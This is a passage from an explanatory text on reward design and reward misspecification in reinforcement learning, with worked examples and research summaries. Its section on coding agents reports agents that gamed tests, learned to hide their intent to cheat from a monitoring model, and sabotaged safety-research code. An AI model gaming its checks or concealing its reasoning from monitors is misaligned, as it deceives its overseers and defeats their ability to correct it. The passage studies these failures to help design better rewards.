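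500 + 3 − 2 − 0.00002 ≈ 501

A parked car gets a reward of 0. The penalty for total damage equals the reward for 0.02 millimetres of progress, so a car that drives forward and then crashes gets a much higher reward than one that stays parked.

Two of the nine reward functions passed this check, and for these Knox and colleagues asked how often a car could crash before the reward function favoured staying parked. One was for crossing an intersection. It gave 1 for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every fifth of a second. A crossing takes about 4 seconds, so success is worth 0.8 and a crash halfway is worth −10.1. A car that waits until the 20-second limit gets −1. If p is the share of attempts that succeed, driving and waiting are equally good when

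−1 = 0.8p − 10.1(1 − p), which gives p ≈ 0.835.

Under this reward function, a car can therefore crash once for every five successful crossings, or once per 110 metres of driving, and still score about as well as if it had waited. This crash rate also depends on how long the car may wait. In scenarios with a blocked view, the same researchers allowed 60 seconds, so waiting the full time scores −3. If a crossing still took 4 seconds, the car could crash once for every two successes and score about as well as by waiting, although nothing about a crash had changed.

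Even under the strictest of the nine reward functions, a car that crashed about once per kilometre would be acceptable. Knox and colleagues roughly estimate that this is 2,000 times the crash rate of drunk drivers aged 16 and 17, though the comparison is unfair to one of the nine, which was written for a racing game. For the intersection reward to rule out driving worse than those drunk drivers', its collision penalty would have to be about 180,000 instead of 10.

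These returns are undiscounted and depend on assumed speeds and distances. More exact figures would be unlikely to reverse a result of 501 against 0. Discounting makes the fault worse, because at γ = 0.99 and ten steps per second, a crash 30 seconds ahead counts for only 5% of its penalty.

Small crash penalties have a practical justification. An untrained driving agent crashes constantly, so with a penalty of 180,000 it may learn never to move, and then it gains no experience. Knox and colleagues accept this but think the answer is to start with a competent policy or to raise the penalty gradually to its true level. Raising it gradually would be shaping in Skinner's sense, since the leniency is withdrawn as the agent improves. If the designer leaves the penalty low, the trained agent is still optimizing a reward that understates how bad crashes are.

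### When the agent gets better

A low penalty may do no visible harm while the agent is too weak to exploit it. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) in four simulated environments, including traffic control and a video game. They wrote proxy rewards with three kinds of fault: wrong weights on the right considerations, a different measure of the same idea, and a measure that covered too small an area or too short a time. They then made the agents more capable, for example by using larger neural networks or training them longer.

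More capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward. In one case, an agent controlled a car joining a motorway, and the proxy was the average speed of all traffic instead of the average journey time. Small networks merged the car into traffic, but larger ones stopped it on the slip road because merging slowed the more numerous cars already on the motorway. This raised the average speed, but the stopped car never joined the motorway. The change in behaviour was abrupt, so tests on the smaller networks would have given little warning.

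Gao, Schulman and Hilton later found a less abrupt pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), where they trained language models against a learned proxy for human preferences. A larger learned model stood in for the true reward. True reward rose and then fell smoothly as optimisation continued, and larger language models did not over-optimise more than smaller ones. So greater capability doesn't always make a faulty reward worse, but designers can't assume that a reward that was harmless for a weaker agent will stay harmless for a stronger one.

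### Rewards written by language models

Language models can now write reward functions as code, which removes much of the labour. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, tested how well this works, mostly on small grid worlds where an agent has to find keys, open doors or reach a goal. A language model wrote a shaping function from a description of the task, and a standard algorithm trained an agent with it. In a second version, the researchers trained an agent briefly, gave the language model the results and a diagnosis of what might be wrong, and asked for a revision, up to three times.

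The table gives the average share of runs in which the agent completed the task.

| | No shaping | One attempt | With revisions | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key and door, large grid | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| Key in a corridor of rooms | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| Gap in a wall of lava | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| Four rooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

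Shaping helped greatly in the first two tasks. In the last two, agents did better without shaping than with any shaping, including shaping written by people.

The single attempts were erratic. When the researchers repeatedly trained agents on the same few reward functions for the key-and-door task, they estimated that differences between the functions accounted for 96% of the variation in success, although with so few functions the true share could be as low as 66%.

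One common fault was "reward flooding", in which frequent small rewards outweigh the reward for finishing. One function gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. The agent walked in circles, much like the boat and the bicycle of earlier decades, and completed the task about 5% of the time. The other common fault was misunderstanding the environment's code, such as confusing the numbers that stand for different actions. This fault disappeared when the prompt described the code in full.

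Much of the large gain from revision may come from telling the language model in advance what people tend to get wrong. In the table, the revised functions also benefited from a written list of common mistakes, which the single attempts did not have. When Wang and colleagues gave both versions the same instructions and warnings, revision had no statistically reliable effect in any of six comparisons across three language models and two tasks. A simple search that tried a few candidates and revised them without a diagnosis also did about as well.

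The diagnosis could also do harm. One rule warned of reward hacking whenever the agent earned a high reward but rarely succeeded. Two simulated running and hopping tasks had no success signal, so the program recorded a success rate of zero and issued the warning every time. The language model responded by removing useful parts of the reward.

### Tests as rewards for coding agents

Developers often train coding agents with a reward for passing a set of tests. This sparse reward is for a result and gives no hints about how to write the program, so it seems to follow Sutton and Barto's advice. But developers want correct programs, and tests check only some of what makes a program correct.

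Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), describe an agent that learned during training to make tests pass without solving the problem. A second model detected far more of these cases when it could read the agent's written reasoning than when it saw only the agent's actions. The researchers then added a penalty for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat. With enough training, the agent stopped revealing its intention but continued to cheat. The penalty was also a proxy, because it depended on what the agent wrote about cheating rather than on whether it cheated.

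In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents about ways to exploit tests and trained it on coding tasks from the company's own training that they knew were exploitable. The model learned the exploits, and at about the same time it began to misbehave in other ways, such as sabotaging code for safety research. When the training instructions said that exploiting the tests was acceptable, the model still exploited them, but most of the wider misbehaviour did not appear. Because the researchers chose vulnerable tasks and supplied the knowledge of exploits, the results are evidence that a faulty test can lead to wider misbehaviour, but they don't show how often this happens.

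This case involves both kinds of failure. The tests rewarded the exploits, so more training on the same tests would not have removed them. The model also generalised from what it had learned and sabotaged safety research, which nothing in the tests rewarded.

### Better designers, more testing or automatic design

Training designers to add up rewards should help with the most common mistake, because the arithmetic is easy. The plate example takes a few lines, and comparing a crash with a parked car takes only a few more. Yet most of the driving researchers' reward functions failed that comparison, even though the researchers were specialists publishing in respected journals and conferences. Neither Booth and colleagues nor Knox and colleagues tested whether designers who learn to check the sums write better rewards.

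Designers also have to choose what to measure, and they can't do that by arithmetic alone. Knox and colleagues consider rewarding a self-driving taxi for the fraction of the route it completes. A taxi that always stops halfway then scores the same on average as one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest, though most passengers would much prefer the second. They suggest expressing every consequence in money, which would replace weights tuned by trial and error with estimates made for other purposes. For example, the US Department of Transportation valued the prevention of one statistical death at $11.6 million in 2020. Knox and colleagues knew of no driving agent trained this way.

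More testing catches the obvious failures. Knox and colleagues think the reward functions in the driving papers had no catastrophic loopholes because their designers had found and removed them by trial and error. But this method tests a reward function with one learner, in the available environments, for the length of the trial. Nearly half of the grid rewards that worked in the easy layouts failed in the hard ones. Knox and colleagues also suspect that designers usually train the final agent for longer than the trial agents, so nobody would have tested the reward on an agent that strong.

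Checking the reward function directly avoids some of these limits, but it is laborious. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which covers autonomous driving, found no comprehensive validation method apart from the eight manual checks. One of these checks is whether the reward encourages undesired behaviour, which the review describes as impractical to verify by hand because driving is so complex. It proposes automatic checks instead, perhaps starting with programs that generate dangerous traffic situations.

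Automatic design has the best results, with revised rewards raising success in the key-and-door task from 2.3% to 97.6%. However, both the revisions and the rival search relied on a program that could tell with certainty whether the agent had reached the goal. The running and hopping tasks had no such signal, and the diagnosis failed there. Coding agents show what happens when the signal exists but is imperfect. A language model could also search for a driving reward that produces few crashes and short journeys, but somebody would still have to decide how many minutes saved would justify one more crash.

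## Treating the written reward as evidence about the task

Specialists write rewards that score a crash higher than staying parked, and an agent that takes such a reward literally has no way to correct it. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed that the agent instead treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants. Designers write a reward with particular environments in mind and check that it works there. The reward is good evidence of what they want in those environments, but weak evidence for situations they never considered.

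Their example is Alice, an engineer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't think of lava, so her reward function doesn't penalise it, and a robot that follows the function literally may drive through it. But there was no lava in training, so a reward function with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour there. The missing penalty is therefore not evidence that Alice considers lava harmless.

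### From the written reward to the true one

The method assumes that a designer is more likely to write a proxy reward the better it works in training, judged by the true reward. Let r̂ be the proxy, r a candidate for the true reward and M the training environment. Then

P(r̂ | r, M) = exp(β·U(r̂, r)) / Z(r)

where U(r̂, r) is the true return in M of an agent that trains on r̂. The number β measures how reliable the designer is. At β = 0 the designer picks a proxy at random, and at a high β nearly always one of the best. The normalising term Z(r) is the sum of exp(β·U) over every proxy the designer could have written, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each candidate:

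P(r | r̂, M) is proportional to P(r̂ | r, M) × P(r)

where P(r) is the probability the agent gave that candidate before it saw the proxy.

Suppose the designer of the five-room building wrote a bonus of 2 for each arrival in L from S, and tested the agent only from S with the door open. Suppose also that the designer could only have written a bonus of 0, 2 or 3. The true reward is either 10 for entering G, with L only on the way there, or 10 for entering G plus 2 for each arrival in L, because L matters in itself.

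| Bonus written | Behaviour with the door open | True return if L is only on the way | True return if L matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | through L to G | 9 | 11 |
| 2 | through L to G | 9 | 11 |
| 3 | shuttles between S and L | 0 | 10.53 |

With β = 1, a designer for whom L is only on the way writes the bonus of 2 with probability e⁹/(e⁹ + e⁹ + e⁰), or about 0.50. For a designer who cares about L, the probability is about 0.38, because they lose little by writing 3 instead. If the agent started with equal probabilities for the two candidates, it now assigns 57% to "only on the way" and 43% to "matters in itself".

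Without the normalising term, the agent would compare e⁹ with e¹¹ and assign 88% probability to the candidate reward in which L matters, only because that candidate gives a higher return to everything the agent might do. Dividing by Z(r) removes this advantage.

After the door between L and G closes, the long route is worth 8.1 under both candidates. Shuttling is worth 0 if L is only on the way and 10.53 if L matters. Its expected value is about 4.6, so the agent takes the long route. It would shuttle only if it assigned more than 77% probability to the candidate that L matters, which it would have done without the normalising term. A more cautious agent, which chooses the behaviour with the best worst case, also takes the long route, because 8.1 is better than 0.

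The agent could also ask which candidate is right. If it knew this before moving, its expected return would be about 9.15. Waiting one step in S for the answer reduces this to 8.2, still slightly better than the 8.1 expected without asking, but waiting two steps reduces it to 7.4.

### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a grid world with four types of terrain: target, dirt, grass and lava. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test map was 5% lava, with dirt and grass in about the same ratio as before. They measured how often the robot entered lava.

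In two versions, the robot could identify each type of terrain directly. One tested for side effects, as in Alice's case. The other tested for reward hacking and gave the robot two sensors that always agreed in training. On the test map, the first sensor read lava as grass and the second read it as the target, so a robot that took the reward literally could drive onto lava if the reward relied on the second sensor.

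The two harder versions had no indicator for lava. For each square, the robot received 50 numbers drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. The designer assigned a reward of 1 to the target, 0.1 to dirt and −0.2 to grass. The researchers either fitted a reward to the raw numbers from 1,000 examples of these three types, or trained a classifier to identify the terrain and based the reward on its output.

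The robot that inferred the true reward and planned for the worst case entered lava less often than the literal robot. It avoided lava reliably when it could identify the terrain, and did about as well when the reward was defined on the raw numbers. All the methods did much worse with the classifier. The literal robot did worse because the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava square as the target. Inference became harder because the training behaviour now depended on the classifier's output, while the candidate rewards were weighted sums of the raw numbers. The robot had to find a sum that matched this behaviour and also estimate how uncertain that sum was.

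The robot did best when it judged each step by the candidate reward function that gave that step the lowest reward. The candidates also needed a common reference point, because adding a constant to one candidate's rewards can determine whether that candidate is ever the worst. Shifting each candidate so that the average features of the training behaviour were worth zero worked best. The experiment shows that the inference can work when the assumptions about the designer hold, but it does not test those assumptions, because the designer was simulated.

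### What the inference takes for granted

The true reward has to be among the candidates. Suppose the designer wants the agent to pick up a parcel in L, so that only the first arrival there is worth 2. With the door closed, the best plan is to go to L, return to S and then take the long route, for 2 + 0.81 × 8.1 ≈ 8.56. This plan isn't the best under either candidate, but the agent still divides 100% of its probability between them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used rewards that are weighted sums of features, and warn that the method can't be expected to work if no such sum comes close to the true reward. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) points out that the candidates can come from a richer set of functions than the proxies the designer could write.

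The designer also has to be competent in the training environment. If the designer writes a bonus of 3 by mistake and L is only on the way, the agent infers odds of nearly 4,000 to 1 that L matters. In Booth and colleagues' study, 5 of 30 people wrote a reward function that failed even in the easy layout. A lower β would make the agent less confident, but it models errors as random, and many participants made the same error of grading situations one at a time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limit and leave systematic errors to later work.

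Shaping raises a further problem because a designer may choose a bonus to help a weak learner, rather than for the best policy the bonus produces. The formula can cover this case if U is the weak learner's return, but the agent then needs to know which learner the designer expected.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes instead that once the true reward is known, the proxy carries no further information about the environment. The layout then can't explain a bonus for L, so the agent can't infer that the designer rewarded L only because it was on the way. This assumption fits a designer who reports preferences with some error better than one who adds hints for a particular building.

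Z(r) takes a lot of computation because the agent has to solve a planning problem for every proxy the designer might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues either used a sample of proxies or replaced the problem with ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. In the second method, the robot computes how it would behave in training under the proxy, then treats that behaviour as β demonstrations by an expert. Both methods require repeated planning, which they call a bottleneck.

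An agent can also be too cautious. Suppose it considers a third candidate, under which entering R1 gives a reward of −20, perhaps because someone has just painted the floor. With the door open, going through L is also best under this candidate, so the bonus of 2 isn't evidence against it. With the door closed, the long route is worth −20 + 8.1 = −11.9 under this candidate, and an agent that plans for the worst case never goes to G. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their robot would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. They expected it to be better to use the probabilities to ask the designer questions.

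### Getting more evidence from the designer

A designer can provide more evidence by writing a separate reward for each environment. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) treats each of these rewards as a separate observation and multiplies the likelihoods. In the five-room building, the designer would notice that the bonus of 2 fails with the door closed and might write 0 for that layout. Under the same assumptions as before, the probability that L is only on the way would then rise from 57% to about 97%.

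They compared this method with writing one reward for all environments, in studies with 30 people on grid worlds and 60 on a simulated robot arm. On average, separate rewards took 51% less time to write and led to 70% less regret in new environments. The advantage largely disappeared when every environment contained all the relevant features or only two of the five. With three, seven or nine environments instead of five, the time saving was no longer statistically significant, although regret was still lower. The researchers also showed participants the desired path, which real designers would have to work out for themselves.

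In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) have the robot propose the next environment, choosing the one where the designer's answer would most reduce its uncertainty about the true reward. In the two-route example, the closed building would be a good choice because the candidate rewards differ there. He and Dragan tested the method on a simulated car changing lanes, with simulated designers and with 14 robotics experts. The resulting rewards caused fewer violations, such as collisions, than rewards revised on random environments or on the most crowded roads. Some of the most useful roads looked easy, including a nearly empty one where the car crashed.

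For each proposal, the program has to plan with every sampled reward in every environment it considers. It can propose only environments that someone has included in the simulator, so if nobody has modelled a closed door, it can't propose an environment with one.

Later work uses other kinds of evidence. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) considers two sources that imply conflicting rewards. Multiplying their likelihoods can be misleading if one source relies on a wrong model of the person, so the paper's method spreads probability over more candidate rewards. This makes the agent safer but gives it less guidance. *CRED* (2026) also searches for informative environments, but it asks people to compare two trajectories, which is easier than writing a reward.

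Other recent methods don't model how the designer chose the proxy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) keeps the written reward and learns a correction from people's preferences, while discouraging changes where the written reward already ranks trajectories correctly. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains the agent against a set of proxies that correlate well enough with the true reward. This resembles planning for the worst case in Lavaland, but the designer must decide how much correlation is enough.

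### Scoring by the true reward

Several checks need no inference about the designer. The easiest is to keep the sparse true reward out of the tuning and use it to score the trained agent. In the five-room building, an agent with a bonus of 3 earns a shaped return of 15.79 but a true return of 0, so the fault is immediately clear from the true score.

With a bonus of 2, an agent that starts in S gets the highest possible true return, 9. You can't tell from this score that the same reward fails when the agent starts in R1 or when the door closes. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) describe the general case in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. A user prefers A to B and B to C, but the agent learns a reward that ranks A first, C second and B last. The agent goes to A and passes the test. If A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, which the user likes least.

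A bad score is also ambiguous, because the agent may have failed to learn from a sound reward. And the score covers only what the true reward measures. If a taxi company counts completed trips, the score won't reflect passengers' discomfort.

### Removing the shaping

A designer can also withdraw the shaping once the agent has learned from it and continue training on the true reward. *CompetEvo* (2024) does this with simulated fighters. Rewards for basic skills dominate at first, then fade to zero by a set generation, after which only winning and losing count. *AtomicRL* (2026) gradually reduces the weight of shaping for a robot that handles objects. In its experiments, dense rewards helped most while the agent rarely succeeded. The researchers suggest that dense rewards can later distract the agent from the final goal.

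Suppose the agent with a bonus of 3 has learned to shuttle, and the designer then removes the bonus. A learner that keeps updating its value estimates lowers them with each unrewarded trip, until going from L to G looks best. But an agent that adjusts its policy directly and has stopped trying other actions now gets 0 for every step, so it has no more reason to change than an agent that has never found the goal. Removal therefore works best if it starts before the agent has settled on a policy, or if the agent continues to explore.

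Removing the bonus corrects a shaped reward that favours the wrong policy, provided the agent can still learn from the true reward alone. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) notes that researchers had tested one removal method, policy-invariant explicit shaping, only in fairly simple environments where agents could consistently obtain some task reward without a curiosity reward. Removing the bonus may also make agents with lasting limits perform worse. For example, the worm-eating bird that could not keep track of where it had looked would get stuck again.

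The method also does not correct a goal the agent has already learned if that goal never conflicts with the true reward in training. With a bonus of 2 and the door open, the agent goes through L to G both before and after the bonus is removed, so further training there gives it no reason to stop treating L as an end in itself.

### Training again in a changed environment

To test whether a reward depends on one layout, the designer can change the layout and train a new agent from scratch. With the door closed and a bonus of 2, the new agent shuttles and earns a true return of 0, which reveals the fault. But the result depends on which change the designer makes, since with the damaged wheel instead of the closed door, even the bonus of 3 looks harmless.

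Training a new agent on a learned reward can expose faults in the reward even when the environment stays the same. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) found in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* that some learned rewards can't train a new agent, even though the agent that trained alongside them did well. How severe these failures were depended on the reward model's design and the data.

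Gleave and colleagues found the same problem with AIRL in the maze with a moving wall. In the original maze, an agent trained alongside the state-only reward scored −5.43, but new agents trained on the finished reward scored −27.3. With the wall moved, new agents trained on the finished reward scored −22.7, while agents trained on the true reward scored −6.59. Fu and colleagues had reported almost no loss after moving the wall. Gleave and colleagues' learned reward also failed in the original maze, so moving the wall was not the main cause of the low score.

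Some faults in a reward appear only after a particular change, such as a new environment. In a grid world studied in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020), a learned reward closely matched the true one on the training data but computed it differently. In a new environment, it would have led the agent to an object that destroyed the goal. Retraining finds such faults only if the designer thinks of the right change and can score the result. Retraining also tests the reward rather than the agent already in use, which may have learned the wrong goal from a correct reward.

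### Measuring the distance between rewards

A designer can also compare two reward functions without training an agent. The comparison should ignore potential-based shaping, which can make equivalent rewards look very different. Gleave and colleagues' measure, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), first converts each reward function R to a standard form:

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + the expected value of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

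The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn independently at random. If the designer adds a potential to R, the extra terms cancel and C stays the same. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a sample of steps and defines the distance as √((1 − ρ)/2). This distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones.

For the five-room building with the door open, we can calculate the distance between the true reward and several altered versions. The random states are the five rooms, weighted equally, and the sample consists of the 12 possible steps, including waiting.

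| Added to the true reward | EPIC distance | True return from S of the best policy for the total |
|---|---|---|
| Potential of 12 for L | 0 | 9 |
| The same potential without the discount factor | 0.07 | 0 |
| Bonus of 2 for entering L from S | 0.08 | 9 |
| Bonus of 3 for entering L from S | 0.12 | 0 |
| Penalty of 1,000 for walking through the wall from S to G | 0.70 | 9 |

A designer who adds shaping to a known true reward can therefore use EPIC to check the code, since any distance above 0 means the addition is not purely potential-based. The size of the distance is much less informative. The missing discount factor ruins the task at a distance of 0.07, while the bonus of 2 is harmless when starting from S, at a distance of 0.08.

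Gleave and colleagues prove that the true return lost by optimising the wrong reward is at most proportional to the distance, even in environments with different dynamics. The bound holds only if the sample covers the steps that the best policies take. In the five-room building, however, the bound for the bonus of 3 is in the hundreds, although at most 9 can be lost.

EPIC can also miss a fault in a place that the sample rarely covers. To test this, the researchers wrote a reward called Mirage, which matches the true maze reward except near a spot behind the wall, where it gives a higher reward than the goal does. When the sample came from an agent moving at random, the EPIC distance between the two rewards was only 0.017, but agents trained on Mirage did very badly. When the sample mixed random and expert movement, which reached the spot more often, the distance rose to 0.397.

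The wall penalty in the table has the opposite problem, because its large distance comes from a step that no agent can take. This matters for learned rewards, whose values for impossible steps are largely arbitrary. In *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) tested a reward that was correct for possible steps and random for impossible ones. In a task with bouncing balls, its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.64, although agents trained on it did well. In a robot-arm task, a reward learned from preferences had a slightly smaller EPIC distance than one fitted directly to reward values, but agents trained on the first scored 32.8 and agents trained on the second scored 82.3.

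Their own measure, DARD, draws the next states from a model of the environment, and it ranked those two rewards correctly. DARD still includes some impossible steps, because one of its terms pairs a state reachable from s with a state reachable from s′. These steps would bring the wall penalty back into the comparison in a building as small as the five-room one. DARD also works poorly when all the steps available from a state earn nearly the same reward, because small errors then dominate the comparison.

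Skalse and colleagues (2023) prove in *STARC* that no measure constructed like EPIC can bound the loss as a share of the range of returns possible in the environment. The wall penalty shows why, because it makes the reward function much larger without changing any policy's return. Their alternative takes the dynamics into account and, according to the survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), bounds differences in performance from both below and above.

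All these measures need a true reward for comparison, but outside benchmarks, designers of learned rewards seldom have one. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing rewards learned by different methods, because agreement makes it more likely that the rewards are right. But methods that learn from the same people in the same setting may make the same mistake.

Using the real dynamics also has a drawback when those dynamics change. While the door between L and G is open, the stored table of old advantages and the shaped reward computed from actual steps agree on every possible step, so a measure limited to possible steps can't distinguish them. EPIC distinguishes them because its averages include the step of pushing at the door and staying in L, which becomes possible only when the door closes.
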